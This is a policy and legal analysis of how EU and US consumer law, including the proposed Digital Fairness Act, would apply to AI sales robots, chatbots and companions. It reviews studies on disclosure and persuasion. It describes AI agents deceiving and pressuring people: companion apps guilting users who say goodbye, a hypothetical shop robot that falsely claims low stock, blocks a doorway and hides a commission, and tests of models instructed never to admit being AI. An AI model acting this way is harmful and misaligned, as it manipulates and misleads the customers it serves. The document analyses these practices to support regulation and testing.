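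Article 10 would prohibit traders from running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behavior. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a similarly worded rule, but it applies only to platforms and excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or data protection law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would close this gap because it would apply to any trader with an online interface.

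A new part of the blacklist would ban ten designs in all circumstances. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report on a leaked draft, lists them:

- making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up
- hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal
- wrongly suggesting that the customer has no alternative
- making false or unfounded claims about a product's availability or popularity
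- repeatedly inserting low-stock warnings during checkout
- preselecting options that add products or extra quantities
- presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice
- constantly pressing customers to change a choice they have already made
- using confusing double negatives
- sending misleading notifications which imply that someone has contacted the user

Most of these practices come from websites, but a voice could carry out many of them without a screen. The list has no general entry for emotional appeals. According to Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*, the European Parliament had asked the Commission in November 2025 to consider blacklisting "emotional or ambiguous wording". The list covers one kind of each by banning the presentation of refusal as wrong and the use of confusing double negatives. A robot that looked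 sad and offered no opinion about the customer's choice would not clearly breach either ban.

The act would also change the vulnerability test, which lets an authority judge a practice from the viewpoint of the people it affects most. The directive refers to consumers who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The act would keep age and credulity, replace infirmity with disability, and add personal misfortunes and other circumstances if they are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

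In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, is critical of it in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She argues that debt, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The disagreement is about the word "gravity". A man widowed within the past month would probably meet the new test. A man who has been lonely for years and talks to a home robot every evening might not, although he may be the more profitable customer.

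An agent that adapts to each customer would face only limited new rules on personalisation. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 leaves this out. If an agent inferred loneliness from a customer's voice and adjusted its sales talk, an authority would probably have to rely on the general rules.

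Any breach of the new chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, while the maximum national fine in cross-border cases would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a chain with €2 billion in worldwide turnover, including €200 million in the affected countries, the Commission's limit would be €120 million and the national limit could be as low as €8 million. The Commission's power would not cover a breach confined to one shop, because under current EU law an infringement has the required "Union dimension" only if it affects at least two thirds of the member states, with at least two thirds of the population.

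None of this is law yet. A year before the proposal appeared, Goodwin thought the act could enter into force by late 2027. It would apply 12 months later, so on that schedule the new bans would apply from late 2028.

### Whether a robot is an online interface

Article 10 and its ten bans apply to online interfaces. A tablet on a robot's chest almost certainly counts as one if it shows the shop's offers, but it is less clear whether the robot's speech and movement do. On that question, a court would probably look at the definition in the Digital Services Act, which covers any software, including websites and apps.

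That definition fits a robot's speech fairly well. The words come from software, and many current robots get them from a language model on a remote server, so they are literally online. A deployer could argue that a customer listening to a machine in a shop is not online in the ordinary sense, and that a robot playing recorded phrases has no connection. Still, it would be odd to ban a chatbot from typing a sentence that a robot may say aloud.

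A robot's movement is harder to treat as an interface. Software controls the wheels, but a robot standing in a doorway obstructs the customer as a trolley would, and a trolley is not an interface. Pointing and gaze are intermediate cases because they communicate. If a robot points at the expensive pan each time a customer asks about the cheap one, the gesture steers the customer as a highlighted button would.

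Whether a robot's speech counts as an interface would matter most for repeated asking. The existing blacklist covers sellers who ignore a request to leave the customer's home and persistent unwanted solicitation by phone, email and other remote media, but not a seller who keeps asking in a shop. If the robot's speech counts as an interface, the new ban on pressing customers to change a choice would apply without proof of any effect. Otherwise the authority would have to show that the asking amounted to harassment or undue influence and was likely to change the average consumer's decision.

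The Commission could add practices to the blacklist without new legislation, but only to its digital part. Sibony and colleagues say this "forgets what happens in real life" and propose letting the Commission update the whole list, whatever technology the seller uses. For example, robots might commonly come uncomfortably close to customers and stay there until they bought something. If the Commission's lawyers decided that this tactic was not digital, banning it would need a vote by the Parliament and the member states' governments.

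The narrower power can be defended. A blacklist entry bans a practice outright, without letting a trader show that it was harmless, and EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislature. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects the question of whether a blacklist entry is an essential element to arise even for the digital list, and a power to ban any sales practice would make it harder to answer. But the general rules of the act already apply offline, so the Commission would be spelling out duties that shops already have.

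### Rules for simulated relationships

A companion app can pressure a user without offering a product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, examined 1,200 replies from six popular companion apps to users saying goodbye, with a language model playing the user. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used a manipulative tactic. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving early or suggested that the companion would suffer alone. Others hinted at something interesting that the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics.

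The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. People who received a manipulative farewell sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as those who received a neutral one. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that measured only time spent would miss these effects. The 14-fold figure comes from the most extreme comparison, and because people normally send few or no messages after saying goodbye, a few extra replies can produce a large ratio.

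Nobody in these experiments bought anything because of the farewell. That would be a serious obstacle to a claim under section 5, since a few extra minutes of chat are hardly a substantial injury, but it is less of an obstacle in the EU. The Digital Fairness Act would state expressly that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Sibony and colleagues note that this adopts an existing interpretation of the directive. A farewell that makes users feel guilty could then count as an aggressive practice if it significantly impaired the average user's freedom to leave. An authority would still have to show that the app had power over the user, which is easier after months of nightly conversation than in an experiment with strangers.

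Article 17 of the proposed act would let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that a trader could reasonably foresee would do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). These features include autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and "certain AI interactions". According to Punto Informatico, the rules for chatbots are aimed especially at those that simulate personal relationships. A shop robot that greets a customer once and recommends a pan is unlikely to be covered.

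Domínguez de Olazábal argues that an off switch puts the burden on users to turn features off. The Commission considered having such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects confusing menus like those for cookies, and worries that companies will cite the switch to defend manipulative designs.

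A switch is also weaker in a companion because the user may have to use it in front of the agent. If the companion pleads to stay as it is, it can put the same pressure on the user as it does when they say goodbye. Article 29 would help because it bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter. "Any conduct" is broad enough to include speech and movement, whether or not the robot counts as an interface.

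China's Interim Measures for humanlike interactive AI services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, have been in force since 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers must give users an easy way to leave and must not obstruct them. They also must not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. This ban also applies to selling, since a purchase can be an unreasonable decision.

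The measures do not cover ordinary customer service or other uses that involve no continuing emotional interaction. Aishida's shop robots therefore seem not to be covered, despite their faces and pet names, and remain under general Chinese consumer law. A home companion that tells stories and talks with older relatives would be much more likely to be covered. The boundary could become difficult to draw if a shop robot remembered a customer and asked after her grandchildren on each visit.

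In September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which concerns children. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that it and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties. The Digital Fairness Act would leave age assurance (checking how old a user is) to the KIDS Act. The Parliament had earlier called for a default minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent agreed.

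The EU blacklist already bans direct appeals to children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. In the Osaka bakery trial, staff said that children heard the robot praise a bread and then asked their parents for it. In the EU, praise addressed to the whole shop would probably be lawful, but telling a child "Ask your mum to get this one" would breach the ban, even if the mother refused.

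### One sales talk, line by line

Suppose a wheeled humanoid robot works in a cookware shop in an EU city. A woman tells it that her old frying pan still works, but the robot tries to sell her a new one for €120. The table lists five parts of its sales talk, the EU rule that applies to each today, and the evidence an authority would need. The dialogue and figures are invented.

| What the robot says or does | EU rule today | Proof needed |
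|---|---|---|
| "Only two of these are left." The stockroom holds 140. | Misleading action; also the blacklist entry on false time limits, if the robot implies that the offer will soon end | The robot's log and the stock records |
| "I'd be so sad if you left without it. My manager will mark me down." | Possibly undue influence | The script, a source of power over the customer, and a likely effect on the average consumer |
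| "Are you sure? Shall I put it in your basket?" It asks this four times after she says no. | Possibly harassment or undue influence | The number and timing of requests, and a likely effect |
| It rolls into the doorway and says, "Let's just finish this first." | Blacklist: creating the impression that the customer can't leave without a contract | Camera footage or movement logs |
| "This is the best one for you." The manufacturer pays the shop €15 for each one sold. | Misleading omission | The commission agreement, the robot's instructions, and a likely effect |

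The stock claim is the easiest to prosecute. The directive names availability as a product characteristic, and a false statement about it encourages people to hurry. The shop could not escape liability by blaming a faulty link to its stock system, because the Court of Justice held in *UPC Magyarország* (2015) that wrong information given to a single customer could be a misleading practice even if the business had not intended it. In the US, the statement would be deceptive under section 5 for the same reasons, with no need to show intent.

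The robot's sadness is harder to judge. "My manager will mark me down" closely resembles the courier's line in *Orange Polska*, and a court might treat the two alike. The deployer would answer that customers pity a courier because he has an employer and a wage, and that the robot has neither. An authority could respond with evidence that customers felt the same reluctance with the robot and acted on it, ideally from a trial that compared the line with a neutral one. The blacklist's ban on saying that the trader's livelihood is at stake would probably not apply, because the robot is not the trader and a bad mark is not a lost livelihood. If the robot's speech counted as an online interface, the future ban on presenting refusal as the wrong choice could cover the line without proof that it affected customers. American law offers little basis for a challenge unless the robot is aimed at children.

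To assess the repeated question, the authority would first establish what the customer could do about it. Four requests in a minute are a nuisance if she can walk away from the machine, but they begin to look like harassment if it follows her round the shop or keeps hold of the old pan she brought in for comparison. The directive lists timing, location and persistence among the factors to consider. Recordings would be valuable because customers seldom remember how many times a seller asked.

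The blocked doorway is the clearest case of unlawful pressure in the EU. Giving the customer the impression that she can't leave without a contract is enough, whether or not she buys. A robot that stalled in the doorway because of a navigation fault and said nothing might not create that impression, but the words "Let's just finish this first" clearly do. In the US, blocking the doorway could qualify as unfair if the customer lost money because she had no reasonable way out, as the owner of the dismantled appliance did. She might also have a separate claim under state law for being confined.

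The conversation doesn't reveal the hidden commission, and "This is the best one for you" may even be true. Customers expect a shop to profit from whatever they buy, so the authority would have to show that the payment affected the advice and that knowing about it would matter to the average consumer. To prove the effect, an expert could give the robot's software the same customers' needs with and without the instruction to favour the pan. If the software recommended the pan to 60% of them with the instruction and 25% without, the commission changed the advice for at least a third of customers, whether or not they noticed.

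## What customers must be told, and whether telling them helps

The cookware robot in the last example could begin every conversation with "I'm a robot" and still not mention that the manufacturer pays the shop €15 for each pan. That would be an identity disclosure but not a commercial one. Most of the new laws on AI agents require only identity disclosure. Commercial disclosure depends on older rules about advertising and unfair selling, which lawmakers wrote before machines could hold a conversation.

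Telling customers that they are talking to a machine may even help a hidden promotion. *Something Smells Fishy* (Hwang, Lee and Yoon, 2025) reports five experiments on sales assistants who were plainly trying to sell. People found an AI assistant's message more credible than a human's because they assumed that a machine was less likely to have a hidden motive. The gap shrank when the AI assistant came with information about the company, which reminded people whose interests it served. Customers who are told only that the assistant is a machine may therefore be less suspicious of its motives, even though they have reason to question them.

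### The duty to say that it is a machine

Five rules cover most cases in the EU and the US.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Robot in a shop | Voice on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | Usually safest to assume it applies | Applies |
| California's bot law | Someone uses an online bot to mislead people about its identity and deceive them into buying | Outside the law | Probably outside the law |
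| Maine's chatbot law | A reasonable consumer could mistake the technology for a human | Only if it could pass for a person | Applies if the voice sounds human |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | A customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with generative AI | Applies when someone asks | Applies when someone asks |
| US ruling on AI voices | A phone call uses an AI-generated voice | Does not apply | Requires consent to the call |

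Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026. It binds the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A shop that buys a finished robot is normally only a deployer, so the duty falls on the robot's maker. A retailer that retrains the robot and launches it under its own brand also becomes a provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, cover systems including humanoid robots, avatars and AI companions. They limit the exception for obvious machines to cases with "almost no doubt left". Visible mechanical parts count in favour of the exception and a human-sounding voice against it. In the Commission's view, a provider can't rely on the exception where the audience includes children, older people or people with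 cognitive disabilities for whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with a machine. Most shops admit such people, and a one-sentence disclosure by the robot is easier than arguing about the exception.

One prominent notice at the start that the system is AI is usually enough. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not, and neither is a distinctive tone or the word "assistant". The system must disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. The European Commission expects reminders where people may become attached to the agent, as with AI companions, and recommends them in long voice conversations, particularly when the system changes roles. A home robot that finishes a story and starts selling has changed roles. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

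Other parts of Article 50 require the shop itself to tell customers if the robot uses their faces or voices to recognise emotions. The shop must also label deep fakes, such as a lifelike avatar of a real presenter that viewers could mistake for the presenter.

California's law is much narrower. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person using a bot to sell something is liable only if they intend both to mislead people about its artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the communication. A person who discloses that it is a bot is not liable under that section. *Business and Professions Code Section 17940* (2024) defines a bot as an automated online account, which excludes a robot on a shop floor. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

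Maine's law, in force since September 2025, reaches further because it covers a chatbot "or any other computer technology" used in trade, whether or not it is online (Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025)). It can apply to avatars and pre-recorded messages, with penalties of up to $1,000, according to *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, a summary by the compliance firm CompliancePoint. But it requires no notice for a robot that nobody could mistake for a person. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer sale generally has to disclose this only when a customer clearly asks, but people in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk uses.

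The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A company therefore generally needs a customer's prior consent before making a sales call with an AI voice, and the message must name the business at the start. The ruling does not require the company to disclose that the voice is AI. It also carries less weight in private lawsuits since the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the act.

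### The duty to say who benefits

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads customers by not disclosing a commercial purpose that isn't clear from the context, if the omission is likely to affect their decisions. A robot that recommends its own shop's pans doesn't need to state its commercial purpose, but one that gives a talk in a residential square on the dangers of old pots does, as does a companion that mentions a brand of tea during an evening chat.

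The directive's blacklist also bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking. This ban could apply to a website chatbot that answers "Which pan should I buy?" with a list ranked by undisclosed payments, although a court would have to decide whether a conversation counts as a search. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, the Consumer Rights Directive requires companies to disclose the main factors behind a chatbot's ranking of offers. The relevant article of that directive covers online marketplaces, so it may not help a customer whose chatbot sells only one retailer's stock.

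Under the European Commission's advice on the AI Act, AI agents that carry out tasks such as negotiating or concluding contracts should disclose the person they act for. This is the closest the Act comes to commercial disclosure, but a robot could follow the advice by saying "I work for this shop" without revealing that a manufacturer pays for each sale.

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, an advertiser should disclose a connection between an endorser and a seller if the audience would not expect it and it would affect how much they trust the endorsement. The endorser can be something that only appears to be a person, such as an avatar. Customers expect a shop's robot to praise the shop's goods, but they may not expect a manufacturer to be paying for the praise. A spoken endorsement needs a spoken disclosure. The guides are not binding, so the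 FTC would have to prove deception under section 5 of the FTC Act.

### When a person is behind the machine

In the Osaka bakery trial, the researchers told the people speaking through the robots not to admit, if customers asked, that they were human. None of the identity laws in the table clearly forbids this. Article 50 concerns interactions with AI systems, and a robot that only relays a person's words is not acting as one. California's definition of a bot excludes accounts that people mostly run themselves. Maine's law protects only consumers who mistake a machine for a human.

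Customers can still lose privacy. People who feel less judged by a machine might tell a robot about debts or a skin condition that they would not mention to a clerk. A remotely operated robot in a customer's home also lets a stranger see inside. Data protection law generally requires companies to tell people how they use what the robot records. If a customer asks whether a person is operating the robot and the operator denies it, the general bans on misleading practices also apply, provided the lie is likely to affect the purchase.

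Companies have a financial reason not to tell customers that human employees work behind a chatbot. *More Than a Bot?* reports a randomised field experiment and an online experiment on such chatbots in customer service. When the company disclosed the human involvement, customers cared more about the impression they made, so they wrote as they would to a person. The chatbot could then handle fewer requests by itself, and the employees had more work.

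Systems that combine AI with human staff are harder to classify. According to the European Commission, a retailer can't avoid the EU disclosure duty merely because an employee could step in. The retailer must disclose AI-generated answers unless human staff are the customer's main contact and have properly reviewed and sent those answers. One employee who glances at the conversations of ten robots would not meet this condition.

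### What happens to sales when the machine identifies itself

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company who received highly structured sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. When chatbots identified themselves at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

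That is a relative fall, so if ten customers in a hundred had bought without the notice, about two would have bought with it. INFORMS's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), applies the figure to any customer who learns about the chatbot before buying, but the paper's abstract applies it to disclosure before the conversation. Some customers received the notice only after the conversation or purchase, and the loss was smaller when disclosure came later.

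Customers who heard the notice at the start were curt and thought the chatbot knew less and cared less, although its script was just as good. The 80% figure is a poor forecast for 2026 because the calls were made before large language models, when few people had heard a machine talk fluently, and the effect was smaller among customers with experience of AI.

Later studies found smaller losses, though none repeats the earlier experiment with a current model and real consumer purchases. In the experiment on Chinese truck drivers, Xu and colleagues found that disclosure cut the chance of a response by about 11%. Interjections and filler words raised that chance by 5.6% and drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1%, and they still helped after disclosure. But the drivers were being offered work, so they had more reason to stay on the line than someone being offered a loan.

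*The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with sales chatbots. Disclosing that the agent was a chatbot lowered trust in the company, which in turn lowered people's intention to buy, even among participants who already knew they were dealing with a machine. The loss disappeared when the chatbot was more sociable. In the third experiment, people with a strong belief in human superiority lost trust if the notice appeared during the conversation, but not if it came beforehand. The experiments measured stated intentions rather than actual purchases, and the journal received the first version of the paper in January 2022.

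The newest field data, reported in Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026), come from a company that sells a sales chatbot. On 20 websites, some visitors could chat with human staff and others with a bot that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Among visitors who chatted, 11.26% of those who talked to the bot and 11.20% of those who talked to staff bought something or became a qualified lead. These percentages leave out visitors who never started a chat, so they would miss anyone deterred by the words "AI shopping assistant". The company also did not test a bot without the notice.

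An experiment on political persuasion gives a much cleaner comparison. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults how strongly they supported a policy, had them talk to a chatbot that argued for it, and asked again. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but what people learned about it differed:

| What participants saw | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
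|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference. After adjustment, the gap between the first two groups was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval of about −2 to 2. Among people who saw only the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

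This could explain much of the difference from the 2019 result. A customer who mistakes the voice on the phone for a person learns something important when told it's a chatbot. Someone using a chat window in 2026 or facing a robot on wheels in a shop usually learns nothing new. Another possible reason is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, while customers could hang up on the bank-style sales calls. The newer experiment therefore can't show whether a label stops people from starting a conversation.

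### Why a "Sponsored" label did less than a full explanation

In the last row of the table, people also saw a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it which position to argue for, how to persuade people, and to conceal that it was doing so. Seeing the card cut the persuasive effect roughly in half. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and a "Sponsored" label seem to have reduced persuasion much less.

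Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 points with the label. The fall was not statistically significant, but the experiment does not show that the label was useless. Calculated from the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one point. Persuasion had added 34 points, so the label removed perhaps a sixth of that increase, and at most about a third.

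One likely reason is that the card in the political experiment covered the method as well as the goal. A "Sponsored" label identifies the favoured book but does not reveal that the chatbot has been talking down the others.

Shoppers have also seen "Sponsored" on search results for years, where it usually means someone paid for the position. They may not realise that in a conversation it can also mean someone paid for the advice. The topics differed too. People often have an opinion on a public policy that they can use to argue back, but few have one on an unfamiliar novel.

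Nobody yet knows whether a full explanation would halve a sales agent's influence. Testing this would take a shop experiment that keeps the products and chatbot the same and compares a plain label with a summary of the chatbot's instructions. Any effect would probably fade as customers get used to the notices.

### What disclosure costs

Telling customers that they are dealing with a machine can drive them away from an agent that would have served them well. Customers in the 2019 calls judged the chatbot less knowledgeable, although it performed as well as proficient staff. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 327 studies, found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) reports that customers still tend to react more negatively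 to automated agents than to human ones. Someone who hangs up on a machine may miss a cheaper loan or avoid an expensive one, and sales figures alone don't show which.

Companies can reduce the loss from disclosure in several ways, though some suit customers better than others. Delaying the notice until after the sales talk worked in 2019, but it would now break EU law, which requires notice by the first interaction. Giving notice before the conversation is lawful and, on De Cicco and colleagues' evidence, may reduce trust only slightly. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment on whether telling people why an AI is phoning them makes them more willing to talk to it.

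Making the agent more sociable is legal in most cases but needs more care. The friendliness that restores lost trust can also increase the agent's influence, so a deployer that adds it should measure how it affects what people buy.

Commercial disclosure has a different drawback. In the political experiment, people who saw the instructions thought less of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. A shop that voluntarily explains its commissions could lose customers to a rival that takes the same commissions without disclosing them. Some customers would also distrust good advice, even though a pan that earns the shop €15 can still suit them perfectly.

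### A sequence for telling customers

No law requires the full sequence below, and parts of it go beyond the legal requirements in some sales. The wording is invented for the cookware robot.

| Moment | Notice | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | "I'm an AI robot, and I sell for this shop." | Speech, plus a lasting label on the robot's chest or screen |
| Before the first recommendation | "The maker pays us for each of these pans, and I'm set to recommend them first. Ask me about the others too." | Speech, plus a mark beside the pan on the screen |
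| When a person starts speaking or listening | "A member of staff has joined and can see and hear you." | Speech, plus a sign on the screen that stays until the person leaves |
| When the agent moves from another task to selling | "The story has finished. Now I'd like to offer you something to buy." | Speech |
| Before payment | The price, the payment from the maker, and any right to cancel | Screen and receipt |

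The first two notices come at different times because customers need them for different decisions. The identity notice helps people decide whether to talk and how much to reveal. They need to know about the payment when they compare pans, and if the robot mentioned it at the door, they may have forgotten by then.

Speech is a robot's main medium for disclosure because customers may be looking at the pans. On-screen text helps people who are deaf or who join halfway through. Customers can always see from the robot's body that it is a machine, but not whether an employee is listening or a manufacturer is paying. A light or chime can draw attention to a change, but most customers won't know what it means without words.

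A telephone agent can only speak, so its notices must be short and come before the sales talk. A livestream avatar needs a label that stays on the screen, because viewers arrive at different times. For a child, "The shop wants you to like this one" may work better than a sentence about commissions.

### Testing that customers understood

The first thing to test is whether the agent admits to being AI when someone asks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that disclosure rates for conversational AI varied significantly between companies' models and between text and voice. A retailer therefore can't assume that a chatbot that discloses this in text will also do so in speech. *RealityTest* (2026) offers a design that a retailer could copy. It gave models the role of a bank's customer-service agent, with no instruction about identity, an instruction to stay in character, or an instruction never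 to admit being AI. It varied how much conversation came before the question and asked each question five times, since a model can answer differently each time.

A cookware chain could do the same with questions such as "Am I talking to a real person?" and "Do you get paid for selling me this?", in every language the robot speaks. If the robot answered truthfully every time in 300 varied, independent tests, its true failure rate would probably be below 1%, since the usual rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit at three divided by the number of tests. Repeating the same question 300 times would provide much weaker evidence.

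The next test is whether customers understand the notice. Asking whether they remember it is a poor substitute, because in the political experiment 29.5% of the people who had seen no label said they remembered one. A tester should therefore question both customers who received the notice and customers who did not, and ask them who the robot was selling for, which products the shop had a reason to favour, and whether anyone else was listening. With 100 customers, a result of 80% correct has a margin of error of about eight points, which is precise enough to identify a notice that most people misread. Older customers and children need their own samples.

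Customers may understand a notice and still buy what the agent promotes, so the tester should also compare purchases. Suppose 27% choose the favoured pan with a neutral robot and 61% with a persuading one. If a notice removed half of that increase, the 61% would fall to 44%, and by the earlier formula the tester would need about 140 customers in each group to detect the change. Detecting a fall to 55%, roughly what the "Sponsored" label achieved, would take about 1,100 per group.

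## Which safeguards and new rules fit the evidence

A notice removes only part of a sales agent's influence, even when customers understand it, so lawmakers and retailers have to decide what else to require. Some think authorities should only enforce existing laws. Others want companies to prove that their designs are fair, or want special rules for machines that act like friends. Some also hope that customers will soon use their own machines to shop for them.

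### Enforcing the law that exists

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the technology industry, argues that existing consumer law already covers most unfair digital practices, and that the EU should enforce and simplify it before adding to it. General bans on unfair practices have the advantage of applying to robots, avatars and future sales technologies without a legal definition of each.

The European Commission's 2024 review of three consumer directives partly supports this view. It found that their broad principles still worked and gave businesses legal certainty, according to the explanatory memorandum to the Digital Fairness Act, but it also found gaps. Most of the cookware robot's sales talk also fell under rules that have been in force for years.

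General bans are hard to enforce because an authority must first learn that something went wrong and then prove it. In the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, which means few customers like them would complain. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive designs, but notes that they spread anyway. In her view, making regulators prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time has produced poor results.

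Some existing law is also less neutral about technology than it looks. The American and EU cancellation rules both leave open whether a robot can count as a visiting seller. Adding one sentence to each that treats a seller's machine as the seller's presence would settle the question, and it would be a much smaller change than writing a new set of rules for robots.

### Making companies prove that a design is fair

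BEUC, which represents national consumer organisations across Europe, wants traders to build in fairness from the start. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes making this "fairness by design" part of professional diligence, the standard of care that EU law already expects of traders. A company would have to check an agent for unfair influence before launching it.

*Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, an article on a website that tracks the act, reports that the Commission's consultation also raised the possibility of reversing the burden of proof where an imbalance between companies and consumers hinders enforcement. EDRi has a similar concern. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the law leaves people to protect themselves against practices that companies design, test and profit from.

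The deployer of a sales agent has the script, the instructions, the commission agreement and the sales records, while the customer has only a memory of the conversation.

The best objection to making every deployer prove that its agent is harmless is that small shops would struggle to do the testing. Showing that a robot shifts purchases by less than about five percentage points would take roughly 1,500 customers for each version tested. A supermarket chain can manage that easily, but a single cookware shop might need years. Under such a rule, small shops would give up on agents or file paperwork that proved nothing.

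A narrower version would avoid most of this cost by making deployers prove only the facts they alone know. The current directive lets courts and authorities require a trader to substantiate factual claims. Lawmakers could extend this power to cover an agent's instructions and commissions. If the deployer could not produce records of these, a court could be allowed to assume that the agent favoured certain products. An honest small shop could comply by keeping a few files.

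### Rules for simulated relationships

China's rules on humanlike AI services apply to agents that offer continuing emotional interaction, whether or not they have a body. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, similarly covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that only do customer service.

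The argument for this approach is that an agent's form doesn't reliably predict its influence. Pooled studies found no significant difference in social presence between robots in the room and robots on a screen, whereas companion apps kept people talking after they said goodbye, using only text. Over months of conversation, an operator also learns what a user worries about, and the user comes to have something to lose by refusing.

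The largest effect on product choices in the research covered here came from a chatbot that people had never used before, and a law limited to relationships with AI companions would not cover it. The evidence on these relationships is about time spent chatting, and no published experiment appears to have measured whether a long-standing companion sells more than a new one. Special rules for companions are a sensible precaution for people who depend on them, but they can't replace rules against hidden steering in ordinary shops.

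### Buyers with agents of their own

In *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), the law professors Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren argued that software that shops for people could help them avoid sellers' manipulation and their own biases. Such software can decline an offer without feeling rude, and it can quickly read all the terms and compare every product on the market.

Some estimates suggest that AI agents will handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030, according to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the summary of a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

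The Digital Fairness Act would regulate these agents. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can, without human intervention, take decisions and actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract. The law firm Bristows thinks this could include simple tools that follow fixed rules, Dolejš reports in the Czech trade press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. A system remains covered even if the user approves every purchase.

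Article 26 places duties on the trader that offers the agent to consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by lawyers at the firm William Fry, that could be an independent company or a retailer with its own shopping assistant. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

- approve every contract the agent proposes
- approve only some contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price
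- approve none, so that the agent buys on its own

The trader would confirm the choice in a lasting form, such as an email, and the consumer could change it at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give the consumer the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity.

If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has any conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for approval, even if the consumer had let it act without approval. Suppose a household lets its agent replace worn-out kitchenware for up to €50 without asking, and the agent finds a suitable pan for €32. If nobody pays the provider, the agent can order the pan. If the manufacturer pays the provider €2 for each one sold, the agent has to disclose the payment and wait for approval. Busch told the Czech publication's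 source that the aim is to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents".

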